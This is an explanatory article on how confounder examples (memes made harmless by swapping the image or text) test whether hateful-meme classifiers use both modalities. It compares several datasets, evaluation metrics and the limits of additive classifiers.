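# Confounder datasets as a test of image and text shortcuts in vision-language classifiers

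## Why a meme classifier may read only the words

A hateful-meme classifier takes an image together with the words printed over it and returns one of two labels, hateful or harmless. Social media companies want such classifiers because people post far more than human moderators could inspect. The difficulty is that the words and the picture can each be innocent while the meme they make is not. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, illustrate this with the sentence "love the way you smell today". Over a photograph of roses it is a compliment, and over a photograph of a skunk it is an insult. Keep the skunk but change the words to "skunks have a very particular smell", and the insult disappears again, leaving a plain remark about an animal. (The example is mean rather than hateful because the researchers did not want to print real hate speech so prominently.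 Hateful memes can work in the same way.)

To label all three memes correctly, a classifier has to use the words and the image together. If it uses only the words, it must give the skunk and the roses the same label, so it gets one of them wrong, and if it uses only the image, it mislabels one of the two skunk memes. The two harmless versions are confounders, which are copies of a hateful meme made harmless by replacing the image or the text. (Statisticians use "confounder" differently, to mean a common cause of two variables.) Facebook AI's Hateful Memes dataset, which contains 10,000 memes, was the first large moderation dataset to include them.

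### Early and late fusion

Late fusion is one of the two main ways to combine the image and the words. One network processes the image, another processes the words, and the classifier combines their outputs only at the end. The simplest version in Kiela and colleagues averages the scores of BERT, a text network, and ResNet-152, an image network. The text network therefore scores the sentence without any information about the skunk.

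In early fusion, one network processes pieces of the image and text together, so its representation of "smell" can depend on whether the picture shows a skunk. VisualBERT and UNITER, which appear in many meme experiments, work this way.

Some designs fall between the two, joining the internal features of an image network and a text network into one list and passing it through a small additional network. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020), the post that announced the dataset, calls this mid-fusion. *Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues, 2024) calls it late fusion. If the additional network has non-linear layers, it can learn some combinations of image and text that an average of two scores cannot capture.

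Early fusion lets the image change how the network treats the words, but nothing in training requires this. Training adjusts the network to label the training memes correctly, using any cue that helps. In the Hateful Memes dataset, the words help much more than the pictures. Kiela and colleagues tested their classifiers on equal numbers of hateful and harmless memes, so guessing scores 50%. ResNet-152 alone reached an accuracy of 52.7% and BERT alone 62.8%. Averaging their outputs gave 63.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. The best VisualBERT classifier reached 69.5%, against 84.7% for human annotators. Early fusion therefore improved accuracy, but the overall figure does not show on which memes.

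A classifier may come to rely on text because the words alone are good evidence for more than half of the hateful memes in the training data. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1,750 of these 3,050 memes carry unimodal hate, meaning that the text or the image is hateful by itself. Kiela and colleagues found that in almost all such cases it was the text. The classifier runs into problems when it also judges memes like the skunk by their words alone.

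### What a shortcut is, and why ordinary tests miss it

A shortcut, as used here, is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but isn't what makes the label correct. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this cue a "shortcut feature" and use "shortcut" for the whole decision rule. Their paper, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collects many cases. Networks that recognise cows on grass can fail on cows at the beach because they used the grass as a cue. A pneumonia detector worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. For memes, Kiela and colleagues worried that words such as "black" and "white" may appear often in hate speech, which would lead a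 classifier to count them against harmless memes too.

Testing on fresh data usually does not reveal such a rule, because researchers normally collect one pool of examples and split it at random into a training set and a test set. A cue that predicts the label in the training set then also predicts it in the test set. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which a small network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the problem: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. All three also work on a test set drawn in the same way, so the score doesn't show which one the network uses. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, the network did no better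 than random guessing, which showed that it had learned to use position.

Suppose that in some pool of memes, "love the way you smell today" appears only over pictures of skunks. A classifier that uses only the sentence will agree on every meme in the pool with one that uses the sentence and the picture together to detect the insult. Ten times as many memes from the same source would not distinguish the two classifiers, but a single meme with the sentence over roses would, because they would label it differently.

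### From visual question answering to memes

Researchers met this problem earlier in visual question answering, the task of answering a free-form question about a picture. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the task in *VQA*, along with a large dataset, but many of the answers could be guessed from the question alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, and they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless the picture contained one.

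Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested whether models' answers changed with the image. They took 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, one model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. Two models with attention, which weights particular regions of the image, did so for 42% and 40%. These results don't prove that the models ignored the images, because an unchanging answer is sometimes right. People asked "What covers the ground?" when the ground was covered in snow, so "snow" was a safe answer every time. Showing that a model neglects the image requires two images for which the same question has different answers.

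Goyal and colleagues collected such pairs by showing crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asking them to pick an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that uses only the question will give the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong. The answers had to be balanced for each question, because if they were balanced only across the whole dataset, the opening words of a question would still have predicted its answer.

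As expected, models trained on the original data scored lower on the balanced test questions than on the original ones. A question-only model dropped from 48.2% to 41.4%, and the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge dropped from 60.4% to 54.2%. The winner led by about 12 or 13 points on both sets, so it did get some information from the images. Patterns in the questions had inflated both models' scores by roughly the same amount.

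The balanced pairs vary the image and leave the words alone. Later work on text edited the words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. An example that someone has edited so that its correct label changes is called a counterfactual example. A network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on rewritten ones. The same kind of network, trained only on rewritten reviews, scored 89.1% on those and 62.5% on originals, which suggests that the rewritten reviews carried cues of their own and were not just harder.

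The second task in Kaushik and colleagues is closer to meme classification because its input has two parts. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier must predict whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A network given only the hypothesis could correctly classify 69% of the original pairs, even though the label describes the relation between the two sentences. Workers therefore edited the hypothesis while keeping the premise, and in a separate job did the reverse. Meme confounders are made in almost the same way, with an image in place of the premise and text in place of the hypothesis.

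In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned the practice into a general proposal that dataset builders slightly edit some test examples so that the label changes but most of the misleading cues remain. The close variants of an original example form its contrast set. One of their ten datasets asks whether a sentence about two photographs is true. They edited both sentences and photographs, for example by changing "chow dogs" to "cats" or by swapping one photograph for a similar one that makes the sentence false. LXMERT, an early-fusion network, scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited examples. It got every example right in only 30.1% of the contrast sets, a measure similar to the correct flip rate for meme pairs. When the researchers tried four of the text datasets themselves, they scored between 0.4 and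 6.8 points lower on the edited versions, so added difficulty explains at most a modest part of such drops.

### Which confounder is which

The clearest convention names a confounder after the part that someone changed. Kiela and colleagues label their illustrations this way, and Aggarwal and colleagues follow them. Lippe and colleagues do the opposite and name the confounder after the part that stayed the same. Applied to the skunk, the two conventions look like this:

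| Image | Words | Meaning | Named after the changed part | Name in Lippe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "love the way you smell today" | mean | original meme | original meme |
| Roses | "love the way you smell today" | harmless | image confounder | text confounder |
| Skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | harmless | text confounder | image confounder |

Some papers use "image confounder" and "text confounder" in opposite senses, which can make matching results seem to conflict. Lippe and colleagues write that UNITER did well on image confounders and struggled on text confounders, while Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that classifiers score higher on text confounders. When the words have changed, Lippe and colleagues call the example an image confounder and Aggarwal and colleagues call it a text confounder, so both found better performance on examples with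 changed words. UNITER did badly when the image had changed.

Readers unsure what Lippe and colleagues mean by "text confounders" can check the term against the paper's reasoning. They conclude that their model relies mainly on text. Such a model should fail when the words stay the same, so the "text confounders" must be the memes with a new image.

Usage can even vary within one paper. In the introduction to *TRACE*, presented at the AAAI conference, Koushik, Treharne and colleagues (2026) call a meme with the same words and a new image a "textual confounder", but they call it an image confounder in the caption of the figure they are discussing. Their main results are scores for whole datasets, so the slip does not affect any number.

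### Macro-F1 and AUROC

Papers also differ in how they evaluate meme classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives each meme a hatefulness score between 0 and 1 and labels it hateful if the score is above 0.5. Two hateful memes receive 0.9 and 0.4, and four harmless ones receive 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of memes given the class's label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of memes in the class that receive the label. The classifier calls two memes hateful and is right about one, so its precision is 1/2. It finds one of the two hateful memes, so its recall is also 1/2, and F1 for the hateful class is 0.50. For the harmless class, precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, here 0.625.

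Averaging the two F1 scores penalizes a classifier that gives every meme the same label. A classifier that called all six memes harmless would have the same accuracy as this one, four out of six, but its F1 would be 0.80 for the harmless class and 0 for the other, for a macro-F1 of only 0.40.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses no threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random hateful meme a higher score than a random harmless one, so 50% is chance. The example has 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one hateful and one harmless meme. The hateful meme scores higher in all but one pair, where it scores 0.4 and the harmless meme scores 0.6, so AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises macro-F1 to 0.83 but does not change AUROC.

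Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main measure for their dataset, with accuracy as a secondary measure. Aggarwal and colleagues report macro-F1. Koushik and colleagues leave AUROC out, partly because a moderation system in use has to work at a single threshold. That objection is somewhat persuasive for confounders. A classifier might score the skunk meme 0.8 and the roses meme 0.7. The correct ranking would count toward its AUROC, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would still flag the roses meme, a compliment, as hateful.

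## How confounder examples are made

A pair of memes is a useful test only if the correct label changes between them. If someone replaces the skunk in a meme captioned "love the way you smell today" with an overflowing dustbin, the meme is still an insult. A classifier that labels both memes insulting is correct, but it would be marked wrong if the test counted the dustbin meme as harmless.

The edit should also be small and leave the other half of the meme unchanged. Printing "the meeting starts at three" over the skunk removes the insult, but it also removes every word of the original, so the classifier might be reacting to the loss of any of them. "Skunks have a very particular smell" stays on the subject and makes a narrower test. The edited meme should look like something a person might post. If all the harmless versions had smudged lettering or badly pasted pictures, a classifier could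 classify them correctly by detecting the editing.

### From a million images to 10,000 memes

Kiela and colleagues started with more than 1 million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators from an outside company then kept only memes in English and rejected any that contained, for example, nudity, calls to violence or content about self-injury. Memes with slurs went too, because a slur is hateful whatever picture it appears over. About 46,000 candidates remained. (The slur filter seems to have missed a few, since a later count of attack types in the development set puts slurs at 2%.)

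The researchers could not release the original pictures because they did not know who owned them. Annotators therefore searched the Getty Images catalogue for a stock picture that preserved the meaning and intent of each meme, and dropped the meme if they found none. They then placed the original words over the new picture with a purpose-built tool. Remaking the memes this way also helps the test, because memes from different websites differ in layout and image source, and a classifier could use those differences as cues. The hateful memes and their confounders are made with the same tool and the same kind of photograph, so a confounder does not stand out as the edited one.

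A different group of annotators rated each rebuilt meme as definitely hateful, uncertain or definitely not hateful. (The paper gives three raters but also five annotations per meme, and its example of a split vote has five votes.) Experts settled cases of severe disagreement and discarded memes they also disagreed on.

The raters used a fixed definition of hate speech, which also determines whether an edit succeeds. It covers direct or indirect attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. Attacks include violent or dehumanising speech, statements of inferiority, calls for exclusion and mockery of hate crimes. Insulting a celebrity for some other reason does not count, nor does attacking a terrorist group. An annotator can therefore make a hateful meme non-hateful while leaving it hostile, for instance by replacing the members of a religion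 with the members of a terrorist organisation.

Agreement on the ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 68.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kiela and colleagues call this moderate. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of memes on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters each called half of the memes hateful, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.684 would mean they agreed on about 84%. In this example they would still disagree on about one meme in six, and each pair has two labels that could be wrong.

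For each meme that the raters found hateful, annotators then looked for the smallest change of image or text that would make it harmless. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real pair from the dataset. The text of both memes advertises "a truck that comes with a dishwasher". With one picture this is a joke about an appliance, and with the other it equates a woman with a dishwasher.

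In the development and test sets, "dishwasher", "black" and "white" are among the ten most common words in both the multimodal hateful memes and the image confounders, which keep the original text. This makes the words weaker evidence of hate than they would otherwise be. None of the three is in the top ten for text confounders, where rewriting the text often removes the suspicious word along with the hateful meaning.

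### When the search fails

Sometimes annotators cannot find a confounder. If no replacement text makes the meme harmless, Kiela and colleagues conclude that the image is hateful by itself. A failed search for a replacement image is weaker evidence that the text is hateful by itself, because annotators can write any text but have to find an existing image. The words may be hateful over any picture, or the annotators may only have failed to find a suitable one.

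The paper acknowledges this ambiguity. Nearly all of the dataset's unimodal hate is in the text, so memes appear to have been labeled unimodal mostly because image searches failed. Some of them may therefore depend on their picture.

After a final round of filtering, exactly 10,000 memes remained. Kiela and colleagues set aside 5% for development and 10% for testing, and an expert checked every meme in both sets. The test set has this composition:

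| Type of meme | Share of test set | Number | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal hate | 40% | 400 | hateful |
| Unimodal hate | 10% | 100 | hateful |
| Text confounder | 20% | 200 | harmless |
| Image confounder | 20% | 200 | harmless |
| Random harmless meme | 10% | 100 | harmless |

A meme counts as multimodal hate only if annotators found both kinds of confounder for it. A full set for 400 such memes would normally be 800 confounders, but the test set has only 400 confounders, so many of its hateful memes are missing at least one.

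The test set also contains less unimodal hate than the training data. Lippe and colleagues count it in 20% of the hateful test memes, compared with 57% of the hateful training memes. Judging memes by their words alone therefore works better in training than in the test.

### The 2024 set of well-known figures

Aggarwal and colleagues made a much smaller set to compare how classifiers respond to changed text and to changed images. They selected 100 hateful memes of well-known people, such as Donald Trump and Adolf Hitler. To make image confounders, they kept the words and manually replaced the person with a counterpart, such as Anne Frank for Hitler. To make text confounders, they kept the picture and rewrote the words with the program Polyjuice.

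Polyjuice, which Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues released in 2021, produces variations of a sentence. It is the language model GPT-2, trained further on pairs of similar sentences. The user supplies a sentence and can specify a type of change, such as negating it, inserting something or swapping a word. The user can also blank out the part to change, and the model fills in the blank. Aggarwal and colleagues chose Polyjuice because it let them control the kind of change and its position.

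Polyjuice receives only text, so it cannot take the picture into account, and changing the sentence may not change the meme's label. Asked to negate "love the way you smell today", it might return "do not love the way you smell today". This is a correct negation, but the meme is still an insult if the picture shows a skunk, so a person has to check the finished meme.

Replacing the person can also fail if the text attacks a religion outright, because the attack remains whichever politician is pictured. The paper says that the researchers picked memes labelled hateful, but it doesn't say that they excluded memes whose text is hateful by itself. An image confounder made from such a meme would still be hateful, and a classifier that correctly labelled it hateful would be marked wrong.

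Twelve volunteers, all university graduates and regular social media users, annotated the memes. They rated how hateful each one was from 0 to 5, judged whether the hate came from the text, the image or both, and pointed out the words or elements that determined their judgment. They also rated their confidence, which averaged 4.38 out of 5. Annotators could discard a meme if they did not know enough to understand it, and the researchers kept only memes that nobody discarded.

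Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters, it can handle any number of them. The alpha of 0.8 does not show that these labels are better than those in Hateful Memes, where kappa was 0.684, because the statistics differ and dropping every meme that puzzled someone tends to raise agreement. The paper doesn't specify which of the annotators' several judgements the alpha describes, or how many of the supposed confounders received a hatefulness score of 0, which would be the most direct check on the edits.

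### Conflicting descriptions of the same set

According to the introduction of the paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, these 100 memes come from Hateful Memes and from HarMeme, a collection of real social media memes about Covid-19 and US politics. However, the dataset section mentions only a search of Hateful Memes.

The two accounts of the celebrities also conflict. In the introduction, the researchers say they selected memes that featured celebrities, but in the later section they say they filtered the data "to exclude any instances featuring recognized celebrities or known figures". The introduction is almost certainly right, because they made the image confounders by replacing the celebrity, and an appendix lists the people they considered. "Exclude" may be a slip for "extract".

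The paper is also unclear about some of its counts. The dataset section refers to 100 figures, but the appendix lists only 43 names, and Nelson Mandela, whom the text twice gives as an example, is not among them. The 100 may be a count of memes. The paper also mentions "a total of 100 benign images and text confounders", which could mean 100 of each kind or 100 altogether, with 50 of each. In a set of 50, each meme has twice the weight it would have in a set of 100.

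The paper mistakenly describes the benign confounders in Hateful Memes as labelled "hateful", when they are harmless by definition. A classifier trained on such labels would learn the opposite of what confounders are supposed to teach. But the paper gives the dataset's share of hateful memes as 37.56%, which would be far too low if confounders counted as hateful, so the mistake is probably only in the wording.

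### MuPHI: a new phrase on the same picture

Finding photographs and editing them by hand is slow, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers began using generative models for much of this work. Saha and colleagues built MuPHI (Multimodal Pragmatic Harm Interpretation) this way. It covers hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud, so its labels are "harmful" and "benign".

One meme dataset started from an existing collection of 1,400 image descriptions, each with a caption. To test the safeguards of image generators, the collection's makers had written each description and caption to be innocent separately and harmful together. A language model removed 111 descriptions that were too abstract to draw, such as "a person with dementia", and the image generator FLUX.1-schnell drew pictures for the other 1,289. One resulting meme shows a small machine with two $100 bills coming out of it and the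 words "look like a million bucks", which together suggest counterfeiting.

At first, Saha and colleagues asked the generator to draw the words on a sign within the picture. Many of the signs were illegible or badly misspelled. A classifier may misjudge such a meme only because it cannot read the words, which makes the meme useless as a test. The researchers discarded these memes, generated the pictures without words, and added the text afterwards with ordinary image software.

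To make the harmless versions, they first used OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 to replace the text inside each finished meme, but this was too expensive for the whole dataset. They then had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, write ten short positive phrases for each scene instead. If the scene included something dangerous or illegal, the phrases had to condemn it or present it in a responsible context. "Never print fake money" would be a suitable phrase for the machine with the banknotes. An annotator chose a matching phrase, and the software printed it on the same picture.

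The picture therefore stays fixed, which is hard to achieve when a generator redraws a meme. The text edit is less controlled because the whole phrase changes. The instructions also ask for an encouraging tone, so a classifier might learn to recognise the tone and ignore how the words relate to the picture.

Two annotators reviewed every meme and marked it "keep" or "revise". Reasons for revision included badly placed text, ambiguous combinations and supposedly harmful memes that contained no real harm. Only 659 harmful memes remained, about half of the 1,289 the researchers had planned. Some of the others were too explicit, and in other cases the image generator kept failing. There are 971 benign memes, but not every meme is part of a pair. Saha and colleagues had 457 MuPHI pairs for testing whether models' predictions flip. All of them are text confounders, so the researchers used Hateful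 Memes for image confounders.

### "Labels or Input?": a new caption on a redrawn picture

Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) automated the process further in *Labels or Input?* to produce extra training data. Their pipeline neutralises the caption but also replaces the picture.

For each meme in Hateful Memes, one model describes the picture, ignoring any writing on it. A second model judges separately whether the caption is hateful and whether the description is. The pipeline continues only if the caption is hateful and the picture is not. GPT-4o-mini then rewrites the caption so that it is neutral or positive but still mentions the group that the original attacked. Finally, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generates a complete new meme from the description and the new caption. This process produced 2,479 harmless memes.

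Keeping the group's name is sensible because if a hateful caption about Muslims becomes a friendly one, the word "Muslims" no longer predicts the label. But the resulting pairs are less suitable for testing whether a classifier combines image and text. Gemini works from a description of the original picture, so both the image and the caption change. The pipeline also deliberately selects memes with captions that are hateful even without the picture. Since the new captions are not hateful, a text-only classifier could label both memes in a pair correctly.

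Singh and colleagues had people inspect 200 of the pairs, and seven of the new memes had no caption. At that rate, about 87 of the 2,479 would lack one. Other memes had misspelled words or a caption that did not suit the picture. One original showed a person with a disability, but the redrawn picture did not, although the edit was supposed to preserve that detail. If a classifier then changes its verdict, the cause could be the missing disability or the new words. The inspectors scored formatting, background fit, caption fit, and overall quality, but not whether the new meme was harmless.

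### MemeCF: descriptions of edits

*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) describes MemeCF as a counterfactual dataset, which suggests that its memes are edited. It contains 9,895 memes from six earlier collections, including Hateful Memes, and has separate parts for harm, hate and sarcasm.

MemeCF's memes are originals, and its edits exist only as written proposals. For each meme, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 assigned a label, identified the smallest cue that determined it, and described a change that should flip the label, explaining why. One meme has the words "shoot them" over a picture of boys with video game controllers. GPT-5.5 labelled it harmless and proposed replacing the controllers with real guns. MemeCF's changes can therefore make a harmless meme hateful as well as the reverse, whereas a confounder always turns a hateful meme into a harmless one.

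Three other models checked the annotations, and Sharma and Patil kept only those with a confidence score of at least 0.9. People then reviewed what was left and removed unclear or unreliable examples. Each entry in the finished dataset contains the meme, its text and label, and the annotations. The paper reports no edited memes, so someone would have to make the proposed edits before MemeCF could be used to test whether they change a classifier's prediction.

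It does offer a picture of where the deciding cues are, at least as GPT-5.5 sees them:

| Part of MemeCF | Cue in text | Cue in image | Cue in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2,374 | 411 | 233 |
| Hate | 2,783 | 377 | 129 |
| Sarcasm | 2,338 | 1,100 | 150 |
| All | 7,495 | 1,888 | 512 |

GPT-5.5 had to name the smallest cue that would flip each meme's label, and for 85% of the memes in the hate part, that cue was in the text. These memes can't necessarily be judged from their text alone, because many multimodal memes may have one such cue in the text and another in the image. For example, changing the words can make the sentence about the skunk's smell harmless, but the insult also depends on the picture.

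Some of the proposals are doubtful even in theory. One meme in the hate part has the words "you can hide but you can't run" over an elderly seated woman who seems to have limited mobility. GPT-5.5 proposed replacing her with a younger woman in the same pose, on the grounds that the meme would then no longer target a protected age group. But the definition that Kiela and colleagues used includes disability as a protected characteristic, not age. The edit therefore fails under either reading of the meme, because a joke about her age was never hateful by that definition, and a joke about her mobility would probably still be hateful with a younger woman in the same pose.

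### Comparing the methods

| Method | Size of edit | Check on the new label | Naturalness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | new image or new text, as small a change as possible | expert check of development and test sets | stock photographs, same tool for all memes | 27 minutes of annotators' time per final meme |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, image | one person replaced | ratings by volunteers | no separate rating | manual editing |
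| Aggarwal and colleagues, text | controlled rewriting | ratings by volunteers | no separate rating | automatic rewriting, then annotation |
| MuPHI | new phrase, same picture | two annotators per meme | generated pictures, clean lettering | generation and review, about half of the harmful memes lost |
| *Labels or Input?* | new caption and redrawn picture | models, with a human check of 200 pairs | some missing captions and misspellings | mostly automatic |
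| MemeCF | a small change, described but not made | models, then human review of the proposals | does not apply | model calls and human review |

The 27 minutes cover the whole process of making a meme for Hateful Memes, including the search for stock pictures and the ratings, so 10,000 memes take 4,500 hours. Automatic methods avoid most of that labour but make the labels less reliable, and reliable labels matter most for a test. A slightly unnatural picture may still give useful results, but a wrong label penalises a classifier that judged the pair correctly. MuPHI and the test portion of Hateful Memes are therefore the safer choices, although even an expert's label depends on a definition that people find hard to apply.

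The size of the edits is harder to compare, because none of these papers measures image edits and text edits on a common scale. Replacing a skunk with roses changes nearly every pixel, while a text edit may change one word out of seven. An image confounder and a text confounder of the same meme may therefore differ from the original by very different amounts, even if both are well made.

Automation has also been limited to text. MuPHI and *Labels or Input?* both create harmless memes by writing new words for existing pictures. A language model can write ten phrases for a scene in seconds, but an image confounder needs a picture that makes one particular sentence harmless. Among these sets, only Hateful Memes and the set by Aggarwal and colleagues contain image confounders, and people chose or edited those pictures.

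## What the scores reveal about a classifier

A text-only classifier gives a hateful meme and its image confounder the same label because they share the same text, as the skunk and roses memes do. It gets exactly one of the two right, so its accuracy on a test made up of such pairs is 50%. Its AUROC is also 50%, because each hateful meme gets the same score as its confounder.

A text-only classifier scores exactly 50% every time, while guessing gives a score of about 50% that varies from one test to the next. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input and labels 102 of the 200 memes in 100 pairs correctly (51%), the change of image must have altered at least one label. But generative models often choose their answers partly at random, so they may label the same sentence differently the second time without using the picture. Saha and colleagues avoided this problem by switching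 the randomness off.

The 50% limit also requires every pair to be complete. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) applied the principle to yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes. A network could answer more than 78% of the original questions correctly without seeing the scene. Crowd workers then rearranged scenes to change the answers, for example by moving the sun into open sky for the question "Is a cloud covering the sun?" On the balanced set, a language-only approach did no better than chance. But about 20% of the balanced test questions still had no partner with the opposite answer, mostly because the people who answered them disagreed with the worker who had made the scene. In principle, a question-only network could get all of those right and half of the others, for a score of 60%. Missing partners in a meme test would raise the limit in the same way.

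### Macro-F1 for a classifier that uses one input

Macro-F1 is harder to interpret on image confounders, because it depends on how often the classifier says "hateful". Suppose a text-only classifier calls both members hateful in a share p of the pairs and both harmless in the rest. Half of the memes it calls hateful are hateful, so its precision for that class is 1/2, and its recall is p. The F1 score for the hateful class is therefore 2p/(2p + 1). For the harmless class, precision is also 1/2 and recall is 1 − p, so F1 is 2(1 − p)/(3 − 2p). The average of the two is

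macro-F1 = p/(2p + 1) + (1 − p)/(3 − 2p).

On complete pairs of image confounders, a text-only classifier has a macro F1 of 1/2 when it calls half of the pairs hateful. The score drops to 0.40 when it calls 10% or 90% of them hateful, and to 1/3 when it gives every meme the same label. Two classifiers that score 0.35 and 0.48 may therefore both be ignoring the images and differ only in how often they call a meme hateful. A text-only classifier can't score below 1/3. A score that low would mean that changing the image affected the classifier's labels, and that it got both memes in a pair wrong more often than it got both right.

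On text confounders, the same classifier can reach 100% without understanding the insult, because the words differ between the two memes. The sentence about a truck that comes with a dishwasher is harmless by itself, but a classifier that treats "dishwasher" as a sign of hate will label the original correctly, and the confounder too if the new text omits the word.

A text-only classifier that solves every text-confounder pair must label the original text of every hateful meme hateful. Image confounders reuse that text, so if the same hateful memes also have image confounders, the classifier labels all of those hateful too. On the image-confounder pairs, p is then 1 and macro-F1 is 1/3, compared with a macro-F1 of 1 on the text-confounder pairs. Accuracy falls less, from 100% to 50%. Aggarwal and colleagues observed a gap in the same direction, also measured in macro-F1.

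For an image-only classifier, the results are reversed. A hateful meme and its text confounder have the same picture, so accuracy on those pairs is exactly 50% and macro-F1 lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Accuracy on image confounders can reach 100%.

A single score for a mixed test set can hide a classifier's reliance on text. The Hateful Memes test set has 1,000 memes, including 200 image confounders. Suppose that each confounder has its own hateful partner in the test set. A text-only classifier must then get at least 200 memes wrong, but it could in principle get the other 800 right. Its limit is therefore 80%, not far below the 84.7% that human annotators reached. BERT, an actual text-only network, scored only 62.8%, but an overall accuracy of 75% would still not prove that a classifier had used any of the images.

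### Using both inputs without relating them

Kiela and colleagues argue that correctly labelling a meme and both kinds of confounder for it requires multimodal reasoning. It does require both the image and the text, as the skunk example showed, but a classifier can use both without accounting for how they relate.

An additive classifier scores the image and the text separately, adds the scores and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose it gives 1 to the skunk, 1 to "love the way you smell today" and 0 to each replacement, with a threshold of 1.5:

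| Image | Words | Sum | Classifier's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "love the way you smell today" | 1 + 1 = 2 | mean | mean |
| Roses | "love the way you smell today" | 0 + 1 = 1 | harmless | harmless |
| Skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | 1 + 0 = 1 | harmless | harmless |

All three labels are correct, although the classifier would give the sentence the same score over any picture. It needs only a list of suspicious pictures and a list of suspicious sentences, and it flags a meme when both appear. The late-fusion classifier that averages the outputs of BERT and ResNet-152 works this way, because averaging adds the sentence's score to the picture's score and halves the total.

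The same trick could work on a whole dataset. A classifier could give 1 to the image and the text of every hateful meme and 0 to every replacement, and it would classify every confounder pair correctly, as long as no image or text from a hateful meme is also used as a replacement. Outside those pairs, it would make strange mistakes. For example, it would flag the dishwasher sentence over a skunk, which is nonsense, because both parts come from memes it flagged.

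### Cases that an additive classifier cannot all get right

Kiela and colleagues have a second illustration, in which "look how many people love you" appears over a tumbleweed. It becomes harmless if the tumbleweed is swapped for a picture of people, or if "love" becomes "hate". They show only these three memes, but the fourth combination is mean again:

| Image | "look how many people love you" | "look how many people hate you" |
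|---|---|---|
| Tumbleweed | mean | harmless |
| People | harmless | mean |

No additive classifier can label all four memes correctly. Let its scores be T for the tumbleweed, P for the people, L for the "love" sentence and H for the "hate" sentence. It flags both mean memes only if T + L and P + H each exceed the threshold, which makes T + P + L + H more than twice the threshold. It passes both harmless memes only if P + L and T + H are each no more than the threshold, which makes the same total at most twice the threshold. The total cannot meet both conditions, so the classifier gets at least one label wrong however much it is trained.

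A fourth meme makes the test harder only if changing both the image and the text brings the insult back. In the skunk example, changing both puts "Skunks have a very particular smell" over a picture of roses, which is odd but harmless. The additive classifier gives this meme a sum of 0 and labels it correctly.

Swapping the words of two hateful memes can also produce such a set. For example, "Love the way you smell today" could go over the dishwasher meme's picture of a woman, and the dishwasher sentence over the picture of the skunk. People would have to check the labels of the new memes, as with any other confounder. If they agree that both are harmless, the four memes have the same pattern as the tumbleweed set, and the same proof applies.

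In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) consider how often additive rules are enough. In their simplest case, the image and the text each have one feature that is present or absent. Additive classifiers can follow 14 of the 16 possible rules for turning these features into a yes-or-no label. The skunk memes fit one of the 14, "mean if both features are present". The tumbleweed memes fit one of the two exceptions, where the label depends on whether the features match. With three features each for the image and the text, Hessel and Lee tried more than 5 million random rules and found none that an additive classifier could follow perfectly. A hateful meme and its two confounders are therefore an unusually easy case for an additive classifier.

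They also generated artificial data in which the label depended only on whether an "image" vector and a "text" vector pointed in broadly similar or opposite directions. A linear model, which is additive, scored 52.8%, close to guessing, while a neural network that could combine the vectors scored 99.0%. (The same paper introduces a way to remove such interactions from a trained classifier.)

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test built on the four-cell pattern. Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model scores how well each caption fits each picture. To pass the text part, it must give the right caption the higher score for both pictures.

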